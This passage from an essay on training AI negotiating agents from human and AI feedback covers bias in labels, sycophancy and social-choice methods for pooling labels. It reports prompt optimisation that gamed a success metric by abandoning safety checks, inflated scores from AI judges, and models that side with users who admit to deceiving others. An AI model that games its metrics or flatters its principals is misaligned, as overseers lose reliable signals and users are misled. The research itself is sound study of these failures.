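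In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked much less of the overseer. A person watched videos of three agents making salads in the game Overcooked and commented on the team at most five times during training. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified which agent each comment concerned and turned the comment into a reward. For example, if the person wanted the red chef to fetch the onion, that agent lost points for being far from the onion. The program then gave a new reward more weight if the team's original score had improved, and less if it had not.

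The researchers compared versions of the method in a kitchen whose layout forces the agents to cooperate. The agents earned 200 points for a correct salad and lost 50 for a wrong delivery.

| How the method used the comments | Average score |
|---|---|
| turned them into rewards without sorting them by agent | 45.3 |
| sorted them by agent | 68.7 |
| sorted them and adjusted the weights | 102.7 |
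| did both, but took comments only at the start | 43.1 |

Sorting the comments helped, but that step also turned loose remarks into structured rewards, so the gain cannot all be due to crediting the right agent. The main methods used for comparison in the study learned from game rewards alone. After 400 rounds of training in the same kitchen, the full method scored 164.8 and the algorithm it was built on scored 19.2, but this comparison shows the value of human comments in general, not of separate labels.

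M3HF also performed only slightly worse than its underlying algorithm when the overseer's comments wrongly claimed that the agents had finished the task and had nothing to improve. The drop was small because the program could check each comment against the game's score. A negotiation between a buyer and a seller has no such score, so an overseer's mistakes would be harder to catch.

Labels on joint behaviour also become ambiguous when several plans would work. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues (2023) simulated a human who worked alongside an AI agent and also labelled the pair's behaviour. In one of their examples, a person moves a peg while a robot holds a plate with a hole in it. Existing methods worked well only if the human had a single plan in mind and the agent knew the human's part of it. Otherwise,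 the agent had to guess what the human would do before it could propose two joint behaviours for the human to compare.

### When effort costs the agent something

If effort has no downside for an agent, a shared reward gives it no reason to hold back, since any improvement raises its own score. But checking a claim or warning another agent takes time and computing power, and a developer may penalize the agent for using them. Under Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of moral hazard in teams, an individual will make an effort only if their own share of the gain outweighs the burden, so they may not make some efforts that would benefit the team overall.

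In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) turned this into a game. Two agents each choose from several options, and the one that looks best is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can discover this. It can either give up some reward to check and then post a warning, or answer an easy question of its own for a reward of 0.35. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both do.

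Suppose each check carries a penalty of 0.20. If both agents check, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.20, or 0.45. If neither checks, both pick the unsafe option and each gets 0.35. If only one checks, it gets −0.20, while the other receives a useful warning, answers its own question and gets 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the agents receive the same team bonus. It arises whenever the penalty is between 0.15 and 0.30. Below 0.15, an agent whose partner checks does best by checking too. Above 0.30, both do better if neither checks.

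Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four frontier models. In one experiment, a script controlled the partner so that a check always led to team success, and the model's share of the team bonus varied. A model that maximised only its own payoff would check whenever its share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost of checking. At a cost of 0.10, it would need a share above 0.45. Across nine costs, three models switched to checking close to this threshold, with an average error of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above.

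Some models helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of these cases and Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some of their written explanations they accepted the loss to spare the other agent an unsafe choice. Fable 5 helped less often when it played the full game with an unscripted partner. It checked 55.6 per cent of the time when checking did not reduce its payoff but only 5.6 per cent when checking reduced it by 0.15, and the pair never succeeded. How often a model helps in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how often it will help in another.

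The study also found a problem with scoring only results. A program called GEPA repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise the game score. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, that the best-looking option was unsafe. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. An overseer who saw only the 100 per cent success rate would have rewarded a team that had almost stopped checking for danger.

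Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, gives a check credit only for the difference it makes. It replays matched situations that look the same but have different hidden dangers, with and without the check. Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 then checked, warned and used the warnings reliably under all the patterns. Three smaller models kept checking but often failed to use what they learned.

### AI judges

People can't read every conversation in a large training run, so developers often use a language model as the overseer. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent this way on role-played social tasks, including negotiation and persuasion, in which each agent has a private goal. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and scores how well an agent achieved its goal, on a scale up to 10. It then rates how much each of the agent's remarks contributed to that result, from 0 to 1. The remark's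 reward is the product of the two numbers. A reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point, and its predictions are used to train the agent, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B.

The method of assigning credit to remarks made a large difference. An agent that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 for achieving its goals on the hardest tasks. Further training that gave every remark the whole conversation's score lowered this to 5.61, while training on a separate rating for each remark raised it to 7.21. The score reached 7.81 when the judge also rated how well the agent built relationships and exchanged knowledge. But when the judge had to rate remarks without seeing how the conversation ended, the trained agent scored 6.69, no better than the imitator.

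Human raters were less impressed, as their goal scores for three of the trained agents show.

| Training | GPT-4o's score | Human raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| earlier method, imitation of successful conversations | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| rewards for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4o scored every agent at least 1.4 points higher than people did. A constant error would do no harm, since training depends on differences between scores, but the gap was widest for the last agent. The two extra kinds of reward raised that agent's score by 0.60 points when GPT-4o did the scoring and by 0.09 when people did. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent did not simply learn what GPT-4o scores highly, because the gains also appeared with five AI evaluators and five conversation partners. People also ranked the three agents in the same order as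 GPT-4o did. Still, AI evaluators may miss the same flaws, and the human scores suggest that most of the final gain came from changes that raised GPT-4o's scores but not people's.

AI judges can also miss what is wrong. M3HF tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of the human commentator. The model saw one frame of video per second and gave vague advice, such as telling the agents to improve coordination, when their mistake was using the wrong ingredients. Its comments helped little. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

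In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), the judge has a narrower job. Two copies of a model play characters with different objectives and look for a plan that serves a collective goal. After every turn, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether they have reached a concrete agreement. If they never do, the reward is zero. That rule encourages compromise, but it would be a poor one for training a delegate whose principal is sometimes better off with no deal.

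Some developers of negotiating agents don't use a judge. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains a seller on how much the final deal is worth to it, with a fixed penalty if there is no deal. The paper avoids rating each turn because the ratings would build in the judge's own ideas about good strategy. Rewards of this kind can produce strong bargainers. A mid-sized model in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. However, a program that computes only the value of a deal cannot penalize a delegate for hiding a worn gearbox.

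### What the overseer does not know

The judge in *Sotopia-RL* reads each agent's private goal before it gives a score. An overseer of real negotiations may have to guess what the parties want, and a wrong guess can make a harmful deal look fair.

Suppose an overseer believes that a seller would accept any price above 20 and that a buyer would pay up to 60. To split the gains equally, it gives the highest reward to a price of 40. The overseer is right about the buyer, but the seller's minimum is actually 45.

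| Outcome | Buyer's gain, as the overseer sees it | Seller's gain, as the overseer sees it | Buyer's true gain | Seller's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sale at 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −5 |
| sale at 52.50 | 7.50 | 32.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| no sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overseer's "fair" price of 40 leaves the seller 5 worse off than no deal. A price of 52.50 would split the real gains evenly, but it looks greedy to the overseer. If the seller's delegate holds out for 52.50, training will push the delegate back towards 40. If the delegate walks away, the overseer believes a gain of 40 was wasted and gives it an even lower score. More labels from the same overseer would only reinforce the mistake.

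Whether an overseer's error harms the seller depends mainly on how the error compares with the gap between the buyer's and seller's true limits. An overseer that knows the buyer's limit and aims for the midpoint will harm the seller whenever it underestimates the seller's minimum by more than that gap. Here the gap is 15 and the error is 25. If the gap were only 2, an error of 3 would be enough.

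A single label from the seller, ranking no sale above a sale at 40, would reveal the problem. The overseer could also ask both sides for their limits, but each would then have a reason to exaggerate. A seller who claimed a minimum of 55 would move the midpoint from 52.50 to 57.50.

### Who would use such an agent?

Even if an overseer had perfect information, principals might refuse a delegate trained for the common good. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report six online studies in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. In one of the studies, described in an early version of the paper (2015), the median stated likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it was self-protective and 19 if it would sacrifice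 the respondent and a family member for the greater good.

A principal also has to consider which other delegates its delegate will meet. No published study appears to have trained the same agents on party labels and on overseer labels and compared the results. The closest is the coin-splitting experiment by Piche and colleagues. Its rewards came from the game, and it replaced separate rewards with a shared one, so it cannot isolate the effect of changing the judge. It does show what a principal would gain or lose by choosing a delegate trained on the sum of both sides' points.

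A self-interested delegate earned more than a delegate trained on the sum, by 10 points a round against another self-interested delegate and by less than 1 point against a delegate trained on the sum. The principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own when they choose how to train their delegates. Advantage Alignment becomes worthwhile for a principal once enough others use it, but training on the sum does not, no matter how many others use it.

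Self-interested agents could spread through imitation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) asked three language models to write strategies for games in which a group shares a resource or a cost. They told the models to be selfish in some cases and to serve the group in others. They then simulated populations in which agents tended to copy whichever strategies earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with low payoffs. A trading platform could prevent this by admitting only delegates trained on its overseer's labels, but it would still have to persuade buyers and sellers not to switch to a rival that lets them bring their own delegates.

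## How do the judgments of interested parties differ from those of outsiders?

A seller who labels a sale at £9,700 as better than one at £8,500 has made no mistake, because the higher price does serve the seller better. Mistakes become possible when the label depends on a further judgment, such as whether an offer was fair. Suppose the van's buyer offers £9,000. The seller would accept anything above £8,000, so this sale would be £1,000 better than no sale. But a seller convinced that £9,500 is the fair price may label walking away as the better choice, and a delegate trained on such labels will learn to lose sales that would have benefited both sides. Experiments on bargaining suggest that people with a stake often misjudge fairness in this direction without meaning to. (Deliberate misreporting is a separate problem.)

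### One court file, two sides

The best-known experiments use the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Two people read the same 27 pages, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant, and each knows the other has identical material. Before they bargain, each writes down what settlement a neutral person would consider fair and guesses what a judge who read the file awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earns a small bonus. The pair then has 30 minutes to settle, and each side pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they don't settle, the plaintiff gets the judge's award of $30,560.

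The first version, published in 1993, had 160 student participants. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses about the award were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their figures for a fair settlement were $17,709 higher. The wider the gap within a pair, the longer the two bargained and the more likely they were to fail to reach a settlement.

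Bias may not have caused those failures, because stubborn people might both predict large awards and bargain hard. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this by varying when pairs learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, while others read it and made both estimates first, then learned their roles just before bargaining. Twenty-eight per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them later. In lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains that the design relies on people finding it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

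The size of this effect is uncertain. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, early knowledge of roles again reduced settlements, but by much less. In their statistical analysis, no effect was more credible than an effect, but they still considered the replication a success. They traced the lost settlements to each side giving more weight to the legal arguments in its own favour.

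The gap between predictions does not explain the failures by itself. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reviews a standard economic model in which a case goes to trial only if the amount the plaintiff expects to win exceeds the amount the defendant expects to pay by at least their combined legal costs. In the motorcycle case, those costs could reach $50,000. A plaintiff who expected $40,000 and a defendant who expected $25,000 would both do better to settle early for anything between $15,000 and $50,000. That range probably narrows because fees already paid are no longer a reason to settle, and because people hold out for what they believe is fair even when it costs them money.

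### Attempts to remove the bias

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own side's position before making their estimates.

| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| pairs | 26 | 23 |
| average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
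| pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Across both groups, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. The percentages are based on few failures, since nine pairs failed to settle under ordinary instructions and one failed after listing weaknesses. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, telling people about the bias had no effect, because people expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

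Later evidence is less encouraging, especially about fairness. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the case to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award, but their views of a fair settlement remained biased. Stark and Milyavsky had removed the phrase about a neutral person from the fairness question, a change that may have invited more partisan answers. They also cite research in which a similar exercise did not help practising lawyers with real cases.

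A developer could ask buyers and sellers to list the weaknesses in their own positions before they label negotiations. On this evidence, that should help more with a question such as "What would an arbitrator decide?" than with "Was the offer fair?".

Hiring a professional to label on the principal's behalf may not help either. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports on 391 law students who took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, in randomly assigned roles, and then predicted who would win. Of the students who had argued for the government, 50 per cent predicted that it would win, compared with 40 per cent of those who had played justices and 20 per cent of those who had argued against the government. For most of the students, the bias had developed within about 40 minutes of receiving their roles.

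Spamann also showed some students a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer". Among students who received their roles in class, the difference between the two sides was 31 percentage points without the reminder and 26 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Spamann points out that a 30-point difference is consistent with 70 per cent of the students having no bias, so a developer should not assume that every partisan label is distorted.

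Paying people for accuracy does little to correct the bias. In Glöckner and Engel's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2010), participants who had left the role of prosecutor or defence counsel still favoured their old side when predicting the court's ruling, even though they expected substantial pay for accuracy. Paying parties for accurate labels would therefore probably not be enough to remove their bias.

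### Fairness with and without a stake

People can favour themselves while applying a respectable principle. Babcock and colleagues describe a study in which students said how much someone should get for working ten hours if another person had earned $25 for working seven. Students who imagined working the ten hours themselves gave an average of $35.24, while those who imagined the other person working them gave $30.29. Pay at the same hourly rate would be $35.71. Konow (2005) reports in *Blind Spots* that, in this line of research, people who imagined working the shorter hours were more than twice as likely to favour equal pay for both workers, while those with the longer hours more often wanted pay in proportion to time. Both rules are defensible, so someone reading a single answer could not tell that self-interest had influenced it.

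People also appear fairer when the stakes are imaginary than when they are real. Konow compares versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. With an imaginary $5, people said they would keep 61.7 per cent on average, and 48 per cent chose an equal split. With a real $5, they kept 77.8 per cent, and only about a fifth divided it equally. Raising the sum to $10 changed little. A seller who rates a hypothetical van sale for a training dataset may therefore be more generous in their labels than they would be when selling a real van.

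Konow's main analysis covers nine experiments with real money and conflicting interests. Bias shrank when people had less at stake and when they had more information relevant to fairness. Konow connects these results to the "impartial spectator" of Adam Smith, who argued that people should judge their own conduct as an uninvolved observer would. In Konow's version, the spectator must be both detached from the outcome and well informed about the case. An overseer who sees only the final price would be detached but not well informed.

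The same bias appears among experienced negotiators. One of the studies Konow reviews asked union and school-board presidents in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable when setting teachers' pay. The unions chose districts with higher average salaries than the boards did. Districts where the two sides' choices differed more were more likely to have had strikes, although a survey cannot establish that the disagreement caused them. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) studied laboratory bargaining in which delay led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the negotiators had more biased views of a fair outcome.

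An outsider's view is not always halfway between those of the parties. The mock justices' predictions were close to the midpoint of the two sides' predictions. But Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) found a different pattern in bargaining between people whose earlier dealings had left one richer than the other. Past winners and losers disagreed about compensation, and unbiased spectators sided with the losers. If only one side's judgment is distorted, averaging the two sides' labels keeps half of the distortion.

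### Choosing before knowing one's position

The late assignment of roles in the 1995 experiment resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues applied this idea to the choice of rules for an AI assistant.

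Across five studies, 2,508 people chose whether an assistant helping a group with unequally placed members should prioritize the worst-off or aim for the largest total for the group. Participants who did not know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to explain their choice in terms of fairness, and to keep to it after learning their position, when they had a selfish reason to switch.

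Such choices could reflect caution, since anyone behind the veil might turn out to be among the worst-off. But Weidinger and colleagues found that neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained them. Their method is better suited to choosing general principles than to labelling particular negotiations, because a buyer who reads a record of a van sale already knows which side to favour. A trading platform could still ask people who both buy and sell, before they know which side they will be on next, which bargaining tactics delegates should avoid.

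### AI models that take the user's side

The closest evidence from AI concerns advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 11 leading models with human judgments. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Some of the conflicts came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. When readers agreed that the writer was at fault, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

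The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either affirmed their side or did not. Those the model affirmed became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

In the experiments, users gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to reconcile. The forum's verdicts are an imperfect standard because the readers heard only one side of each dispute, but the experiments do not depend on those verdicts being correct.

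Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a consistent habit. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent trained only to maximise that score will flatter every time, even though users preferred the candid answer 40 per cent of the time.

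For a delegate, part of the risk is in what it reports to its principal. If a sale falls through, a seller may rate a report that blames an unreasonable buyer higher than one that says the asking price was too high. The flattering report could also harden the seller's view of a fair price, which would distort the seller's later ratings. Cheng and colleagues studied advice rather than negotiation, so nobody has yet measured this feedback loop in delegates.

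Labels from an AI overseer can also be biased. A model that tends to side with whoever tells the story may favour the seller if it reads only the seller's account. The overseer should see at least the full record of the negotiation, and ideally both principals' comments on it.

### What the parties know and outsiders bring

Outsiders have weaknesses too, and one is that they may not know enough about the parties' interests. The overseer in the previous section who misjudged the seller's minimum price rewarded a sale that left the seller worse off than no sale. Some priorities are also hard to see in a transcript. A seller who is about to move abroad may prefer £8,500 today to £9,000 next month, and an overseer who compares only the prices would label that choice a mistake.

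In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that often only the people in a situation can anticipate how a decision will hurt them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels.) The argument draws on standpoint epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they can know. In these cases, a wide range of labellers matters more than a representative sample, because each kind of person may notice a different harm.

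Outsiders with no stake in a particular deal can still have loyalties. Konow describes two surveys that asked business executives and randomly chosen members of the public mostly the same questions about fair prices and wages. The questions were hypothetical, so neither group stood to gain from its answers. Yet the share who called a practice unfair differed significantly between the groups on 82 per cent of the questions, and each time the executives favoured the firm more than the public did. In another survey, students in several poorer, formerly socialist countries put more weight on economic growth and less on helping the needy than students elsewhere did. A panel of overseers from one country or profession may therefore agree because its members share a bias.

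Outsiders can also misread the task. Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to labellers to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeller could take that as asking for company policy, a personal opinion or the community's standards. Coyne suggests this vagueness may partly explain why labellers in published studies often disagree. Outsiders have less reason to read a long negotiation carefully because they don't have to live with the outcome.

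### What a label is for

Whether a biased party should label depends on what the developer wants from the label. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labels. In the first, extension, labellers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the second, evidence, labels help to establish a fact or what a community believes, neither of which depends on the designers' views. In the third, authority, labels count because of who gave them, and they can settle a question that has no independently correct answer.

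Published projects have used all three. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened labellers partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. In early work, Anthropic treated labels more as evidence and let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A method called jury learning fits authority, because the person deploying a system chooses which groups' labels should decide the outcome, and in what proportions.

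Applied to the van sale, the distinction assigns different questions to different people.

| Question | Role of the label | Suitable labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Did the seller's delegate follow the platform's rules? | extension | a reviewer trained by the platform |
| Did it mention the worn gearbox? | evidence about a fact | anyone who reads the record carefully |
| Would most people consider its bluff acceptable? | evidence about a community's standards | a representative sample of outsiders |
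| Is £8,500 today better for the seller than £9,000 next month? | authority | the seller |

The last row goes beyond Coyne's argument. Coyne doubts that a lone labeller has any authority just by being a labeller, and mainly considers a representative group that acts as a "mini-legislature" for the public. A principal's claim to authority is different, because the delegate acts on the principal's behalf and the principal lives with the result. Coyne does list consent among the sources of authority that philosophers recognise, and a principal who appoints a delegate decides what the delegate may agree to.

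That authority covers only the principal's own interests. The seller is entitled to refuse £9,000 for any reason. But the seller's opinion that £9,000 is unfair is also a claim about the buyer, who has just as much standing to disagree. Both parties' opinions are weak evidence about fairness, for the reasons the motorcycle experiments revealed. A single label on a whole negotiation mixes the question of the seller's interests with the question of fairness, so a developer cannot tell whether the seller rejected the deal for practical reasons or out of an inflated sense of what was fair. Coyne's main recommendation is to separate such questions, collect labels for each, and choose suitable labellers for each.

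Quality checks need to differ as well. Agreement among labellers is a sensible test when they all report whether the delegate mentioned the gearbox, but not when the buyer and seller report their own priorities, which ought to differ. A developer who discards the seller's labels because they conflict with the overseer's has reverted to extension, whatever the seller was told. Coyne warns that a company can do this while advertising that other people made the decisions, which makes the company seem less responsible for any harm even though it kept control.

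## Can conflicting labels be combined into one objective?

Suppose a trading platform is considering a change to how its delegates bargain. The change would make two parties better off by 2 units each and a third worse off by 5, so total welfare would fall by 1. The platform shows the parties pairs of bargaining records, one with the change and one without. Each party labels which record in a pair better serves its own interests. The platform then removes the names from the labels, pools them, and fits one reward model to them.

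If gains and losses are measured in the units of the Bradley-Terry scores, a party that gains 2 picks the change 88 per cent of the time, and the party that loses 5 picks it 0.7 per cent of the time. The average across the parties is 59 per cent. The reward model therefore scores the change 0.36 higher than no change, and training moves the delegates towards the change even though it lowers the parties' total.

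The third party's loss counts for so little because that party can do no more than reject the change almost every time. If the loss were 500 instead of 5, the change would still get 59 per cent of the labels. Collecting more labels would not help unless someone recorded who gave them, because three parties that each gained 0.36 would also favour the change 59 per cent of the time, with the total rising by 1.08.

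### Pooled labels and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a pooled reward model ranks options when it is trained on comparisons between them. Given unlimited labels and the freedom to assign any score to any option, the model ranks the options by how often each one wins, on average, against the others. This is a voting rule called the Borda count.

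*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) contains a short proof that options with higher win rates against a randomly drawn rival must end up with higher scores. Fitting stops when each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate.

Suppose five parties choose among contract terms X, Y and Z, and always pick the option they prefer. Three of them rank the terms X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with Y and 60 per cent with Z. Y wins 40 per cent against X and 100 per cent against Z, an average of 70 per cent. Pooled training therefore favours Y, although three of the five parties prefer X to Y, and it would favour X if Z were not in the dataset.

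Adding Z changed the winner, even though every party ranks Z below Y. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models make this problem common because they produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. Whoever chooses which records to label can influence the result without changing any labels. One remedy is to give less weight to options that are similar to many others, but someone then has to define how similar two options are.

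The Borda count has the advantage of favouring options that most parties find acceptable, such as Y, which nobody ranks last, over divisive ones, such as X, which two parties rank last. It also limits the influence of parties with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues think could sometimes prevent harm. But their own example shows that limiting this influence can also cause harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but much worse for the students who need it.

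The researchers also tested pooling on real labels. In a dataset from Anthropic, some labellers had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on both sets of labels.

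The researchers' alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when labels conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of that range reduced the figure to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. These labellers were following different instructions rather than defending different interests, but combining their labels raises the same problem.

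### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, taken in the worst case with unlimited labels. A distortion of 2 means that a method may achieve only half the best possible average utility. Each party's utility for an option lies between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably labels follow utility. If β is 5, a party picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons.

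When each party gives only one label and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that values one option at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority gives that option 0 and every other option a tiny positive value. If the groups have the right sizes, every comparison comes out even, so no method can find the special option except by luck. Yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other option.

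Standard pooling has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of that expression, or about 6.4 when β is 5, and show that the true worst case exceeds 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. Instead of using scores, it looks for a way of answering that no other beats in more than half of the comparisons, choosing at random among several answers if necessary. It would not help the third party in the opening example, because with only two options the change still wins 59 per cent of the comparisons.

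Pooling can do far worse when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays at the minimum. This happens when the labelled options differ greatly from what the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad pooling can be when the labelled options come from the model itself. Worst-case limits are also a poor guide to typical losses.

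A developer can reduce the loss by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the minimum guarantee to several overlapping groups at once. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This could help a platform vary how delegates report to different principals, but a van's price has to be the same for the buyer and the seller.

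### One reward model for each party

If developers record which party gave each label, repeated comparisons show how much each party cares. A party that would lose 5 from the change picks it about once in 150 comparisons, and a party that would lose 2 picks it about once in eight. Developers can fit a reward model to each party's labels and then combine the scores with a welfare function. The utilitarian rule adds the parties' scores, the Nash rule multiplies them, and the worst-off-first rule uses only the lowest.

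The table applies all three to the opening example, assuming each party starts with 6 units, and adds two other possible changes. The last column gives each outcome's average win rate against the other three if the parties' labels are pooled.

| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 | 41% |
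| original change | 8 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 64 | 1 | 43% |
| moderate change | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 252 | 4 | 58% |
| large change | 12 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 168 | 2 | 59% |

The utilitarian rule picks the large change, the Nash rule the moderate change, and the worst-off-first rule no change. All three rank the original change last, but pooling ranks it above no change.

Each rule has a weakness. The utilitarian rule allows a large loss for one party if the others' combined gain is slightly larger. The worst-off-first rule would block any gain to the first two parties, however large, if it lowered the worst-off party's score by a fraction of a unit. The Nash rule is a compromise between them. Doubling one party's scores would not change its result, because every product would double, but the result depends on where each party's zero is set.

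In the van sale from the first section, the buyer's gain over no sale is £10,000 minus the price, and the seller's is the price minus £8,000. The product of the gains is highest at £9,000. If the fitted scores instead put the seller's zero at a sale for £7,000, the product would be highest at £8,500. Comparisons between sales can't correct this error, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gaps between scores. To correct it, the parties would also have to compare sales with no sale.

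Separate reward models also need more data. Zhong and colleagues reduce this need by assuming that all parties judge by the same few factors and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Suppose M parties each label n pairs of records, each record has d features, and there are r shared factors. The method judges each policy by the least favourable scores that the labels still allow, then picks the best. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a constant, the result falls short of the best possible welfare by no more than

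C · √[(r² + d r² ln d / M + ln(M/δ)) / n].

C measures how poorly the records cover the best policy, for the party with the worst coverage. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels from each party. All three welfare functions have a limit of this form, so a developer can choose among them on ethical grounds without changing how the data requirement grows.

Sharing helps when there are many parties. With 1,000 features, three factors, 1,000 parties and δ at 5 per cent, the terms above n add up to about 80. If each party's reward model learned alone, the figure would be about 1,000. With sharing between only a buyer and a seller, it would exceed 30,000, so sharing would offer no advantage. A platform would need to learn the common factors from many buyers and sellers before it could estimate what matters to any two of them.

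Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 24 simulated parties with three distinct sets of preferences. It came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately, and both approaches did better than pooling when labels were plentiful. The pooled models fell well short of the best Nash welfare even with thousands of labels from each party, or when every party had equal weight. The researchers designed the preferences to conflict and assumed that all parties labelled honestly.

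When labels record who gave them, developers don't always need many from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which one comparison per person could not distinguish a population that was indifferent between two answers from one that was strongly divided over them. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person were enough to recover the full mix of preferences, so developers could apply any welfare function.

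### What Arrow's theorem rules out

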